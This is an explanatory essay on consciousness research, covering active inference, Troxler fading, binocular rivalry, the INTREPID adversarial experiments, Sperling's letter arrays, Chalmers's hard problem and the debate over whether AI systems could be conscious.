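The evidence for the reverse case, awareness without attention, is weaker. In 2002, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues had people do a demanding task with letters in the middle of the screen while a photograph flashed to one side. People could say whether the photograph contained an animal almost as well as when they ignored the letters. They could not do the same when they had to tell apart simpler shapes, such as a rotated T and a rotated L.

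These people knew that photographs were coming and that they would be asked about them, so they probably kept some attention in reserve. In 2011, Michael Cohen and colleagues found that harder central tasks made people worse at categorising scenes, and that many people failed to notice an unexpected scene. So the photographs probably needed only a little attention. Half of the viewers in Michael Pitts's experiment missed the squares while watching the discs around them, which fits the same conclusion.

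The evidence therefore suggests that attention and awareness are not the same thing, but people may still need at least some attention to become aware of anything.

### Seeing as looking

Friston, Hohwy and others defend a stronger claim, that the contents of awareness can change only if the person actively samples the world, by moving her eyes or head or by shifting attention. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, in which Jonathan Robinson and colleagues describe a planned test of this claim, sums it up as "to see is to look". On this view, active sampling may not be sufficient for a change in awareness, so there could still be attention without awareness.

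Robinson and colleagues use "attention" for any control of precision that follows from a policy, which is much broader than the usual meaning and includes eye movements. On this definition, they think existing findings of awareness without attention are probably compatible with active inference, even though such awareness would at first seem to refute it. They accept that someone still has to make the case.

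The definition covers things that happen to a person as well as things she does. Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics*, count the involuntary capture of attention by a striking stimulus as active inference. When the refrigerator stops and the silence draws the listener's attention, proponents can therefore say that she "looked". But the silence must have affected her brain before it could draw her attention, so the unexplained signal seems to come first and cause the shift of attention.

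Robinson and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to abolish all active inference without making a person unconscious. If so, nobody could test whether an awake person's awareness still changes without it. They instead test a weaker prediction, that awareness should change later, or not at all, with less active sampling.

### Why images fade

The best support for the role of sampling comes from an illusion called Troxler fading. If you stare at a cross in the middle of a page, blurred patches of colour around it gradually fade into the background, then return as soon as you move your eyes. Parr, Corcoran and colleagues (2019) modelled this in *Perceptual awareness and active inference* with a simulated viewer who can look at one of four patches at a time.

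The simulated viewer starts out certain about what is in each place but believes that the world may change, so it grows less sure about any patch it is not looking at. Because its preferred policy is to look where it would learn most, it moves its eyes to the patch it is least sure of, which renews its belief about that patch, and it continues this way around the picture. When the modellers give it a strong preference for seeing the cross, it keeps its eyes there, and its beliefs about the patches decay.

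The table gives an example with invented rates of change. Each patch has four possibilities, so a probability of 0.25 means she has no idea which is right.

| Steps since she last looked | Belief in the original patch, if she assumes a 10% chance of change per step | Belief, if she assumes a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.82 |

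Parr and colleagues predict that people who think the world is more changeable, as measured by other tasks, should see the patches fade sooner. They also predict that drugs affecting noradrenaline should change the time to fading, because the brain may use noradrenaline to represent this kind of precision. Both predictions could easily turn out false, so they are useful tests.

The usual explanation of fading is that cells at the edge of the retina adapt. Parr and colleagues accept this but think it is incomplete, because peripheral vision is always poor, yet people normally go on seeing what they have just looked at. On their account, losing the signal makes a patch fade only if the brain also assumes that the patch might have changed.

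Their model explains why a viewer who stares at the cross stops being sure of the patch, but it needs a further step to explain why she seems to see that nothing is there. The simulated percept is an average of the possible images, each weighted by its probability, so uncertainty appears as a washed-out picture. People who stare at the cross, however, see a plain background where the patch was and can say with some confidence that it has gone. If their beliefs were evenly divided, they should say that they couldn't tell.

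### Rivalry as a search for information

Parr and colleagues apply the same idea to binocular rivalry, with an "L" shown to one eye and an "R" to the other. Although the viewer cannot look at the letters separately, she can attend to one at a time. While she attends to the L, she treats the signal about the R as noise, so her uncertainty about the R grows until she switches, as in the simulation by Whyte's group. In the error account of rivalry, by contrast, the unexplained signal from the other eye unsettles the current percept.

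In the model, attention is the choice of which signal to treat as precise, and awareness depends on the resulting beliefs. Those beliefs in turn affect attention, because they determine where the viewer can learn most. Parr and colleagues suggest that this mutual influence may explain why researchers find attention and awareness so hard to separate.

Some of the model's behaviour matches what is known. A simulated viewer who believes the world is very stable keeps her belief in the unattended letter, so her percept changes less at each switch. In the extreme case, she would see a constant mixture of both letters, as a minority of people do. If the R is much less reliable than the L, she stops switching and attends only to the L. Giving her something else to attend to slows the alternation, as it does in experiments.

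The model is less convincing about timing. In the simplest simulation the percept switches four times a second, while real viewers usually see each image for a few seconds. Small differences between the letters make the switches less regular, but Parr and colleagues say the model makes no strong predictions about their frequency. Voluntary control is another difficulty. Neisser and Becklen's viewers easily switched attention between two films when both eyes saw both films, but found it hard when each eye saw a different one. If rivalry consists of shifts of attention, it is not clear why these shifts should be so much harder to make on purpose. Parr and colleagues reply that the mechanism is involuntary and unconscious, but this does not explain the difference.

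Whyte's group predicts a trade-off between reward and image quality, and the reward half already has some support. *Reinforcement of perceptual inference* (2014) reports that reward and punishment change what people see during rivalry, as they change which actions people repeat. The trade-off itself has not been tested, but the formula for ambiguity gives a specific prediction. Suppose that the signal from the house is right 90 percent of the time, and the experimenter dims it in steps to 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent. The ambiguity rises by 0.18, then 0.11, 0.06 and 0.02. The extra reward needed at each step to hold the viewer's attention should shrink in the same proportions, which a simple preference for bright pictures and money would not predict.

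### The INTREPID collaboration

INTREPID is an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories design experiments together and record their predictions in advance. Friston leads the active inference side. An earlier adversarial collaboration, reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), produced results that challenged both theories it tested.

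Giulio Tononi represents integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the structure of causes and effects within a system. On this theory, even a silent neuron contributes, because it could have fired. Cyriel Pennartz represents neurorepresentationalism, another predictive theory, which holds that consciousness arises when the brain combines predictions about many features and senses into a rich picture of the surroundings. In this theory, moving and attending can help but aren't necessary.

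The test of active inference uses motion-induced blindness. While a pattern of crosses rotates on the screen, a still picture of a face to one side seems to vanish, though it stays on the screen. Participants press a button when it disappears. In the active condition, they then move their eyes to the face's location after a signal. In the passive condition, they keep their eyes still while the whole display moves to bring the face to the centre of their gaze. The display's movement copies an eye movement recorded on an active trial, so the image should sweep across the retina in the same way.

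In the first experiment, people press a button when the face reappears. Active inference implies that it should reappear sooner in the active condition. In the second experiment, the computer removes the face as soon as the person's gaze comes within a certain distance of it, and adjusts that distance until people see the face half the time. If looking helps, active viewers should still see the face when it disappears at a greater distance from their gaze. People also have to recognise the face and rate their confidence, which makes it harder to pass the test just by saying "yes" more often. Laboratories in Melbourne and Jena each follow the same plan, with a target of 55 participants.

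Robinson and colleagues predict with high confidence that active viewing will show an advantage. The other two theories are compatible with either an advantage or no difference, and their supporters are less confident in these predictions. An advantage would therefore be only modest evidence for active inference, while finding none would be strong evidence against it.

To illustrate how large the asymmetry could be, suppose the three theories start out equally probable. Suppose also that the chance of an advantage is 90 percent under active inference and 50 percent under each of the other two, and that the only other possible result is no difference.

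| | Active inference | Integrated information theory | Neurorepresentationalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After an advantage for active viewing | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| After no difference | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The consortium may combine all its results using a Bayesian method of this general kind, which accounts for how confident each side was in each prediction. Corcoran, Haun and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness*, describe it as a way to measure support for each theory across quite different experiments. The method cannot show that any of the three theories is true, since a fourth might predict the results better.

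An advantage for active viewing could also have other causes. Moving the eyes may raise arousal, which makes faint things easier to detect. Robinson and colleagues will measure pupils and heart rate to account for this, but they also interpret arousal as a form of mental active inference, so the two sides may disagree about what the measurements mean. The researchers will also discard any trial on which the face reappears more than a second after the signal, which could work against active inference by excluding the slowest passive trials.

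### The other two experiments

The other INTREPID experiments mainly test integrated information theory. In the one Takahashi and colleagues describe, mice see two striped patches and lick left or right to show which side the midpoint between them is on. The researchers use light to switch off neurons in the primary visual cortex that are not responding to the patches. Integrated information theory implies that the mice should lose their sense of space on one side even if those neurons were already silent. Neurorepresentationalism implies a loss only if the neurons had been active enough to influence others. Active inference implies no such loss, but is compatible with the mice becoming faster, better or worse at the task. Because that prediction is so loose, we can learn little about active inference from this experiment.

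Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, compare the predictions of three theories using the blind spot, the gap in each eye's view where the optic nerve leaves the retina. People judge distances, sizes and curved movements around the gap, and around the same place in the other eye's view. Integrated information theory implies that space should seem distorted there, and perhaps smaller. Neurorepresentationalism implies little or no distortion. Active inference implies that judgements should be right on average but more variable, because the brain has less information from that area.

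The protocols report pilot work but no results from the main experiments. Data collection for the motion-induced blindness study was under way in December 2025. The blind-spot team had expected results by the end of 2025 but was still recruiting when its protocol appeared in January 2026.

### How far a success would reach

Chis-Ciure (2026), in *No Support Beyond Reach*, warns that adversarial tests can favour the theories they are supposed to put at risk, because supporters may treat a success as evidence for the whole theory and blame a failure on a detail of the measurement. He proposes that a success should count for a claim only if the matching failure would have counted against it.

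Robinson and colleagues partly meet this standard, because they say in advance that finding no difference would be strong evidence against their theory. But they also say that attention, which they count as a form of action, will eventually bring the face into awareness in the passive condition. Finding no difference would therefore count against the claim that eye movements speed up awareness, though supporters could still maintain that awareness never changes without active sampling. By Chis-Ciure's rule, an advantage for active viewing would then support only the claim about eye movements. To test the claim that awareness never changes without active sampling, its supporters would have to specify a change in awareness that they would accept as a counterexample.

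## Does explaining access explain experience?

Suppose one of these accounts succeeds completely, and researchers can measure precision or error in the listener's brain and forecast, to a tenth of a second, when she will notice that the refrigerator has stopped. They would have explained how the change became available to her for report and reasoning, but perhaps not why she experienced anything. Ned Block argues that people experience more than they can access, so an account of access would miss some experiences. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that even if experience and access always went together, an account of access would not explain why there is any experience.

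### Seeing more letters than one can report

Block's best-known evidence comes from an experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed an array of letters, such as three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People who tried to write down the whole array managed a little over four letters, but often insisted they had seen more.

To find out whether they had, Sperling played a tone just after the letters disappeared. People had to report only the top row after a high tone, the middle row after a medium tone and the bottom row after a low tone. They got about three of the row's four letters right. Since they could not know in advance which row they would have to report, about three quarters of every row must have been available, or roughly nine of the twelve letters. If only 4.3 letters had been available, scattered at random over the array, people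 would have got about 1.4 from the chosen row. When the tone came a second after the letters disappeared, the advantage had almost gone.

Block concludes that the viewer briefly experiences all or nearly all of the letters as specific shapes, but can move only about four of them into working memory before the rest fade.

How damaging this is for a theory of access depends on what "available" means. Participants could have reported any one of the nine letters if the tone had picked its row, so each letter was accessible individually, though not all of them together. Whyte and colleagues require only that a belief be able to guide a choice, so they might count all nine as accessible. But on the precision account of attention, the tone makes the brain give more weight to the fading signal from one row, and so makes the belief about that row more precise, rather than just revealing a belief that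 was already there. The nine letters would then have become accessible row by row, as the tone directed attention to them.

### Richness as a prediction

A predictive theorist can also explain why people feel they saw everything. Suppose the brain is 99 percent sure that each of the twelve places held a letter of some kind, but gives the right letter in each place only a 40 percent probability. If it treats the places as independent, it would be 89 percent sure that all twelve held letters, but would expect to name only about five. A viewer with these beliefs could sincerely say she saw a full array of letters. She would be aware of a confident, general belief about the array and would mistake it for twelve specific ones.

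Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider found support for this in 2009. They put shapes that were not real letters into arrays like Sperling's, and people tended to take them for letters. So at least part of what viewers believe they saw comes from what they expect. Kouider and colleagues later proposed that people are partially aware of the letters they cannot report, picking up their strokes and positions but not their identities. This fits a hierarchical model well, because a person could have access to one level of a stimulus and not to another.

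Sperling's tone might even change what people experienced. In 2013 Claire Sergent and colleagues drew people's attention to the place where a faint patch had been, up to 0.4 seconds after it vanished, and people became more likely to say they had seen it. If attention can make a stimulus conscious after it has gone, a correct report after the tone does not show that the letter was conscious before the tone.

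These findings weaken Block's inference considerably, but they do not show that he is wrong. A viewer who mistakes odd shapes for letters may still have had a detailed experience of the real ones. Both sides accept the same scores but disagree about how viewers experienced the letters before the tone, and asking viewers about this would draw their attention to the letters. Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett object that no experiment could ever confirm an experience cut off from every kind of access. Block can reply that researchers, including physicists, accept unobservable things when a theory needs them to explain the rest of the data. He would then need a theory that explains something the partial-awareness account cannot, and the letter-array experiments have not yet provided the data for one.

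### The hard problem

*Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 1995) separates the "easy" problems of consciousness from the hard one. The easy problems include how a brain tells stimuli apart, directs attention, controls behaviour and reports its own states. Chalmers calls them easy only because scientists know what kind of answer they need, and he expects the details to take a century or two. Conscious access is one of the easy problems. To explain how someone can report a sound, researchers have to find the mechanism that makes the information available for speech. The hard problem is why the working of such a mechanism comes with experience. This argument does not depend on how many letters people experience.

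Chalmers's argument rests on whether a person who accepts an explanation can sensibly ask for more. A student might learn how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, then complain that nobody has explained why it is a gene. She would be confused, because a gene just is something that does that job. But he holds that a student who learns how the brain detects a sound, combines it with other information and reports it can still sensibly ask why the listener also hears something.

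He applies this to global workspace theory, which he regards as a promising account of what the brain makes widely accessible. If workspace theorists add that people experience the contents of the workspace *because* the rest of the brain can use them, he asks why wide accessibility should give rise to experience. The same question arises if the explanation is instead that a hypothesis has the highest posterior probability, that a belief can guide a choice, or that the brain judges something to be present.

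One reply is that experience might be identical with some brain process even though nobody could work this out from the meanings of the words, just as water is H₂O although people could once sensibly ask whether it was. *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* defends a physicalism of this sort. Chalmers's usual answer is that the facts about H₂O molecules explain why there is a clear liquid in lakes that boils and freezes, and leave nothing about water unexplained, whereas a brain process may explain everything a listener does and reports without making it any clearer why she has an experience.

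A theorist's two main options are then to accept the identity as a basic fact or to try to show that her theory closes the gap. Four groups working with predictive processing or the free-energy principle have offered responses.

### Whether feeling could go on unfelt

Solms replies that Chalmers "is focusing on the wrong function" and should have started from feeling. He thinks it is reasonable to ask why visual processing does not go on "in the dark", as Chalmers puts it, but perverse to ask the same about feeling.

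Solms assumes what he needs to show, because the word "feeling" already implies that someone feels something. Chalmers can still ask why the process that Solms identifies with feeling is felt, and Solms grants that unfelt signals could conceivably have served the same function.

He adds that this is true of any biological function. Animals can get about without legs, but legs are still how people walk. The comparison shows that a function can have more than one possible mechanism, but it does not answer Chalmers. We could work out that someone walks from a full description of their legs and how they move, but we could not work out that an animal feels anything from a full description of its changing prediction errors and precisions.

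Solms tries to supply the missing step. An animal must keep needs such as hunger and tiredness distinct, and he argues that bare quantities cannot do this, so the needs must differ in *quality* as well as amount. But "quality" can mean a category or a feeling. A spreadsheet can keep water and sleep in separate columns, and a formula can weigh them differently as conditions change. The columns differ in category, but presumably nothing in the spreadsheet has a feeling.

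Solms's other reply is more promising. He thinks physiology and experience are two appearances of one underlying process, much as lightning and thunder both come from an electrical discharge. On this view, the brain does not produce experience, just as lightning does not cause thunder. Solms therefore looks for laws that describe physiology and experience equally well. One example is the limit on how many items people can hold in mind, which is found both in what they experience and in how their synapses behave.

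The identity could be true. But in the case of lightning, physicists can also derive the flash and the bang from the way a discharge heats the air until it glows and expands violently. Solms can derive changes in arousal and behaviour from his equations for how error and precision change. He gets to the feeling by stating that rising uncertainty "just is" bad from the organism's point of view, but "bad" could merely mean that the organism is less likely to survive.

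### Redness and pain as inferences

Andy Clark, Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson ask why people find experience so puzzling, which Chalmers calls the meta-problem in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*. Saying things like "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" is behaviour, so scientists should be able to explain it by ordinary mechanisms, whatever the answer to the hard problem.

Clark, Friston and Wilkinson (2019) argue in *Bayesing Qualia* that the brain infers the qualities of experience, which philosophers call qualia, as it infers everything else, rather than starting from them as raw data. When a shopper looks at meat under a butcher's pink lamp, the middle levels of her brain's hierarchy sum up a mass of input as "red". That is very reliable as a summary, but it does not settle whether the meat is red or only the light is, so she can be sure that the meat looks red but unsure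 that it is. Similarly, a patient can be certain of a toothache when the dentist finds nothing wrong with the tooth.

Clark and colleagues think the puzzle comes from this separation between appearances, which are certain, and their causes, which are not. An agent that can model itself will notice that it knows how things look even when it does not know how they are. It will then represent the appearances as a special kind of thing that it cannot reduce to anything in the outside world, and wonder what they are.

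The proposal explains why people trust their experience more than their opinions about the world. It has more trouble explaining why experience seems mysterious, because the same separation exists for beliefs. Someone can be certain that she *believes* the shop is open and find it closed, yet hardly anyone is baffled by how a brain could have that belief. Chalmers (2018) raises this difficulty for several other solutions to the meta-problem, including those that appeal to immediate knowledge of our own states. Clark and colleagues could answer that the puzzling states belong to the middle levels, which summarise sensory input, whereas a belief about a shop is more abstract. But then certainty alone does not create the puzzle, and they need to explain what it is about sensory summaries that does.

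One candidate explanation, which Chalmers finds promising, is that the brain invents simple qualities as a convenient code. It has little information about the physics of surfaces, so it marks similar surfaces with the same "red" instead of describing the complicated ways they are alike. It might label its own states in the same way and so take them to have simple, non-physical qualities. A further problem is why people readily accept that colours may not exist outside the mind but refuse to accept that their experiences may not exist inside it. The proposal by Clark and colleagues helps here, because if the brain treats its middle-level summaries as certain, we should expect people to resist giving them up.

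Any solution must also explain why some people are not puzzled. Chalmers cites a survey of professional philosophers in which 56 percent favoured a physical view of the mind and 27 percent a non-physical one. Every philosopher presumably has middle levels of processing that summarise sensory input with confidence, so Clark and colleagues would need another explanation for this disagreement, such as differences in education or in how much people trust an intuition.

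Even a perfect explanation of the puzzlement might leave the hard problem in place. Illusionists think it would remove the problem. They argue that if we could explain why people believe in experience without mentioning experience, the belief would be true only by luck, and we should give it up. Chalmers replies that neuroscientists could explain our beliefs about tables in terms of brain processes, without mentioning tables, yet those beliefs are not true by luck, because tables cause them. Experience might likewise cause our beliefs about experience. He has some sympathy for the idea that, wherever access occurs, experience carries out the underlying processes. In that case, a theory of access would describe what experience does without saying what it is.

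Unlike illusionists, Clark and colleagues accept that qualia are real, and they identify them with the middle-level states of which the agent is certain. This identity faces the same question as Solms's. The brain also makes middle-level inferences that nobody experiences, so certainty has to distinguish the experienced states from the rest. Chalmers can then ask why the brain's certainty about a state should make that state experienced.

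### Explaining what experiences are like

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell writes in *Could AI become conscious?* (2026) that Anil Seth, in his book *Being You*, urges researchers to start with what he calls the real problem, where they can make progress by experiment, rather than the hard problem. Mitchell's own list of topics open to experiment includes wakefulness, attention, working memory and emotion, which Chalmers would mostly call easy problems. Seth emphasizes the character of experience more, and wants to explain why a particular experience is the way it is and not some other way.

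A tomato on a table looks solid and real, although only its front is visible. Seth attributes this to the brain's predictions about how the view would change if the person walked round the tomato or picked it up. Some people with synaesthesia see a colour whenever they read a certain letter, but they do not usually take the colour for a real property of the page. Seth argues that this is because the brain makes few predictions about how the colour would change as they moved. An experimenter could test the idea by checking whether virtual objects look less real when they respond wrongly to a viewer's movements.

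An explanation like this explains more than a theory of access would, since a person can have equal access to a real tomato and a synaesthetic colour. It connects a difference between two experiences with a difference between two sets of predictions, but it does not explain why either set comes with experience. Chalmers expects the structure of experience to match the structure of what the brain makes accessible, and he builds this into his theory, in which experience is not reducible to anything physical. Finding many such matches would therefore support Seth's programme without counting against Chalmers.

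Seth could reply that researchers can already use his approach. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites a review that found over 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and a survey in which only 35 percent of experiments were designed in advance to test a theory's predictions and only 7 percent tested more than one theory. In such a field, asking why a tomato looks solid is a sensible way to make progress. But studies of this kind also rely on what participants report, so if Block is right about the letters, they will miss any experience that people cannot report.

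### Being conscious and simulating it

The three previous responses try to explain experience or the puzzle about it. Wiese and Friston (2021), in *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle*, instead ask what distinguishes a conscious system from a simulation of one. They agree that the free-energy principle is not a theory of consciousness, but think it can contribute to one by narrowing down which systems could be conscious.

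Wiese and Friston distinguish two kinds of probability. One is how often a group of auditory neurons fires at a certain rate, which a physiologist can measure. The other is a probability that the same firing may encode, such as the brain's 95 percent confidence that a compressor is running. They argue that an explanation of consciousness must refer to the encoded probabilities, because we can learn what the brain is computing only from them. Like Hohwy and Seth, they hope to explain the correlations between brain activity and consciousness rather than just record them.

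They treat such computations as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. This helps in cases where nobody can report anything, such as "islands of awareness", which are pieces of brain tissue that might be conscious despite having no connection to the senses or muscles. Surgeons could create such an island when they disconnect a diseased hemisphere to stop seizures. We could conclude that the tissue was not conscious if it lacked a computation that consciousness required, but finding the computation would show only that the tissue might be conscious.

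The distinction between being and simulating follows from what the free-energy principle describes. The principle treats the physical process by which a system keeps itself in existence as inference, so the inferences belong to the system that persists. If a laptop simulates a thirsty antelope, the simulated animal will "die" without water, but the laptop will not. The laptop needs electricity and a working fan, and none of its calculations about waterholes help it get them. It might therefore carry out the right computations without being the kind of system those computations describe. A robot that had to find its own power and repair its own parts would be a better candidate, and Wiese and Friston allow that an artificial system could have experiences.

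Someone who thinks consciousness is a matter of computation need not accept this argument. Although a simulated storm makes nothing wet, a simulated calculator really does add. The argument works if consciousness is more like a storm than addition, and we cannot tell from the free-energy principle which it resembles.

The distinction between a system and a simulation of it also applies to everything the free-energy principle covers. A simulated bacterium is not a bacterium, for the same reason that a simulated antelope is not an antelope. The distinction can therefore rule out some systems as mere simulations, but it cannot identify which of the remaining systems are conscious, because the principle is so general. Wiese and Friston would need a further condition for that, and Chalmers would ask why a system that met it should have experiences.

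### Artificial systems

Seth, Block and Giulio Tononi took a stricter position in *Nature* in 2026, arguing that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes, and that researchers should assume it is not. They reasoned that intelligence differs from consciousness, that running the right computation may not be enough, and that consciousness may depend on the material of a living brain. Seth similarly ties consciousness to being a living organism in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*.

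Mitchell agrees that current systems give us no good reason to think they are conscious, but he finds little evidence for the claim about materials. The *Nature* article mentions metabolism, electromagnetic fields and the chemistry of synapses without showing why any of them should matter for consciousness. He also suggests a middle position, that consciousness depends on what a brain does, but that this is not the step-by-step logic of a digital computer. He is surprised that Seth, who wants researchers to set the hard problem aside, relies here on the definition of consciousness that creates it. If we explain perception, attention and feeling by what their mechanisms do, we will have no obvious reason to deny consciousness to a machine whose mechanisms do the same things.

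Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, makes a related objection to the first argument. Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence so broadly, as "doing, or performing functions", that any ability a scientist could measure in a machine counts as intelligence and never as evidence of consciousness, even if it closely resembles an ability that accompanies consciousness in people. Yet researchers have learned about human consciousness by comparing conscious with unconscious processing, and the differences they found were in functions such as the wide availability of information and the ability to judge one's own states. Fleming thinks experiments should settle whether these functions need biology, and that it is arbitrary to suspect a hidden biological ingredient in consciousness but not in planning or imagination.

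Block can answer the charge of arbitrariness because, on his view, experience differs from access and planning does not. A machine might make information available for reasoning and report, and so have access, without experiencing anything. But if no function counts as evidence of experience, it is hard to see what does, in a machine or in another person. Block himself relies on people's reports and abilities when he interprets Sperling's letter experiments. He could say that people, unlike machines, share his biology, but then the case against machine consciousness would depend on the claim about materials that Mitchell finds unsupported.

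In a post on his blog, *The Elusive Self*, Fleming says he expects the idea of an experience separate from all function to disappear. Many people in the nineteenth century thought that living things must contain a vital spark, and they gave up the idea as biologists explained heredity, evolution and the chemistry of cells. Fleming also suggests that "consciousness" may be a placeholder for things we do not yet understand about ourselves.

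Chalmers had rejected this comparison in 1995. Explaining life meant explaining how organisms reproduce, adapt and use energy. Vitalists doubted that physical mechanisms could do these things, and biologists showed that they could. Chalmers does not doubt that a physical mechanism could detect a refrigerator stopping and report it, so showing him such a mechanism would not answer his question.
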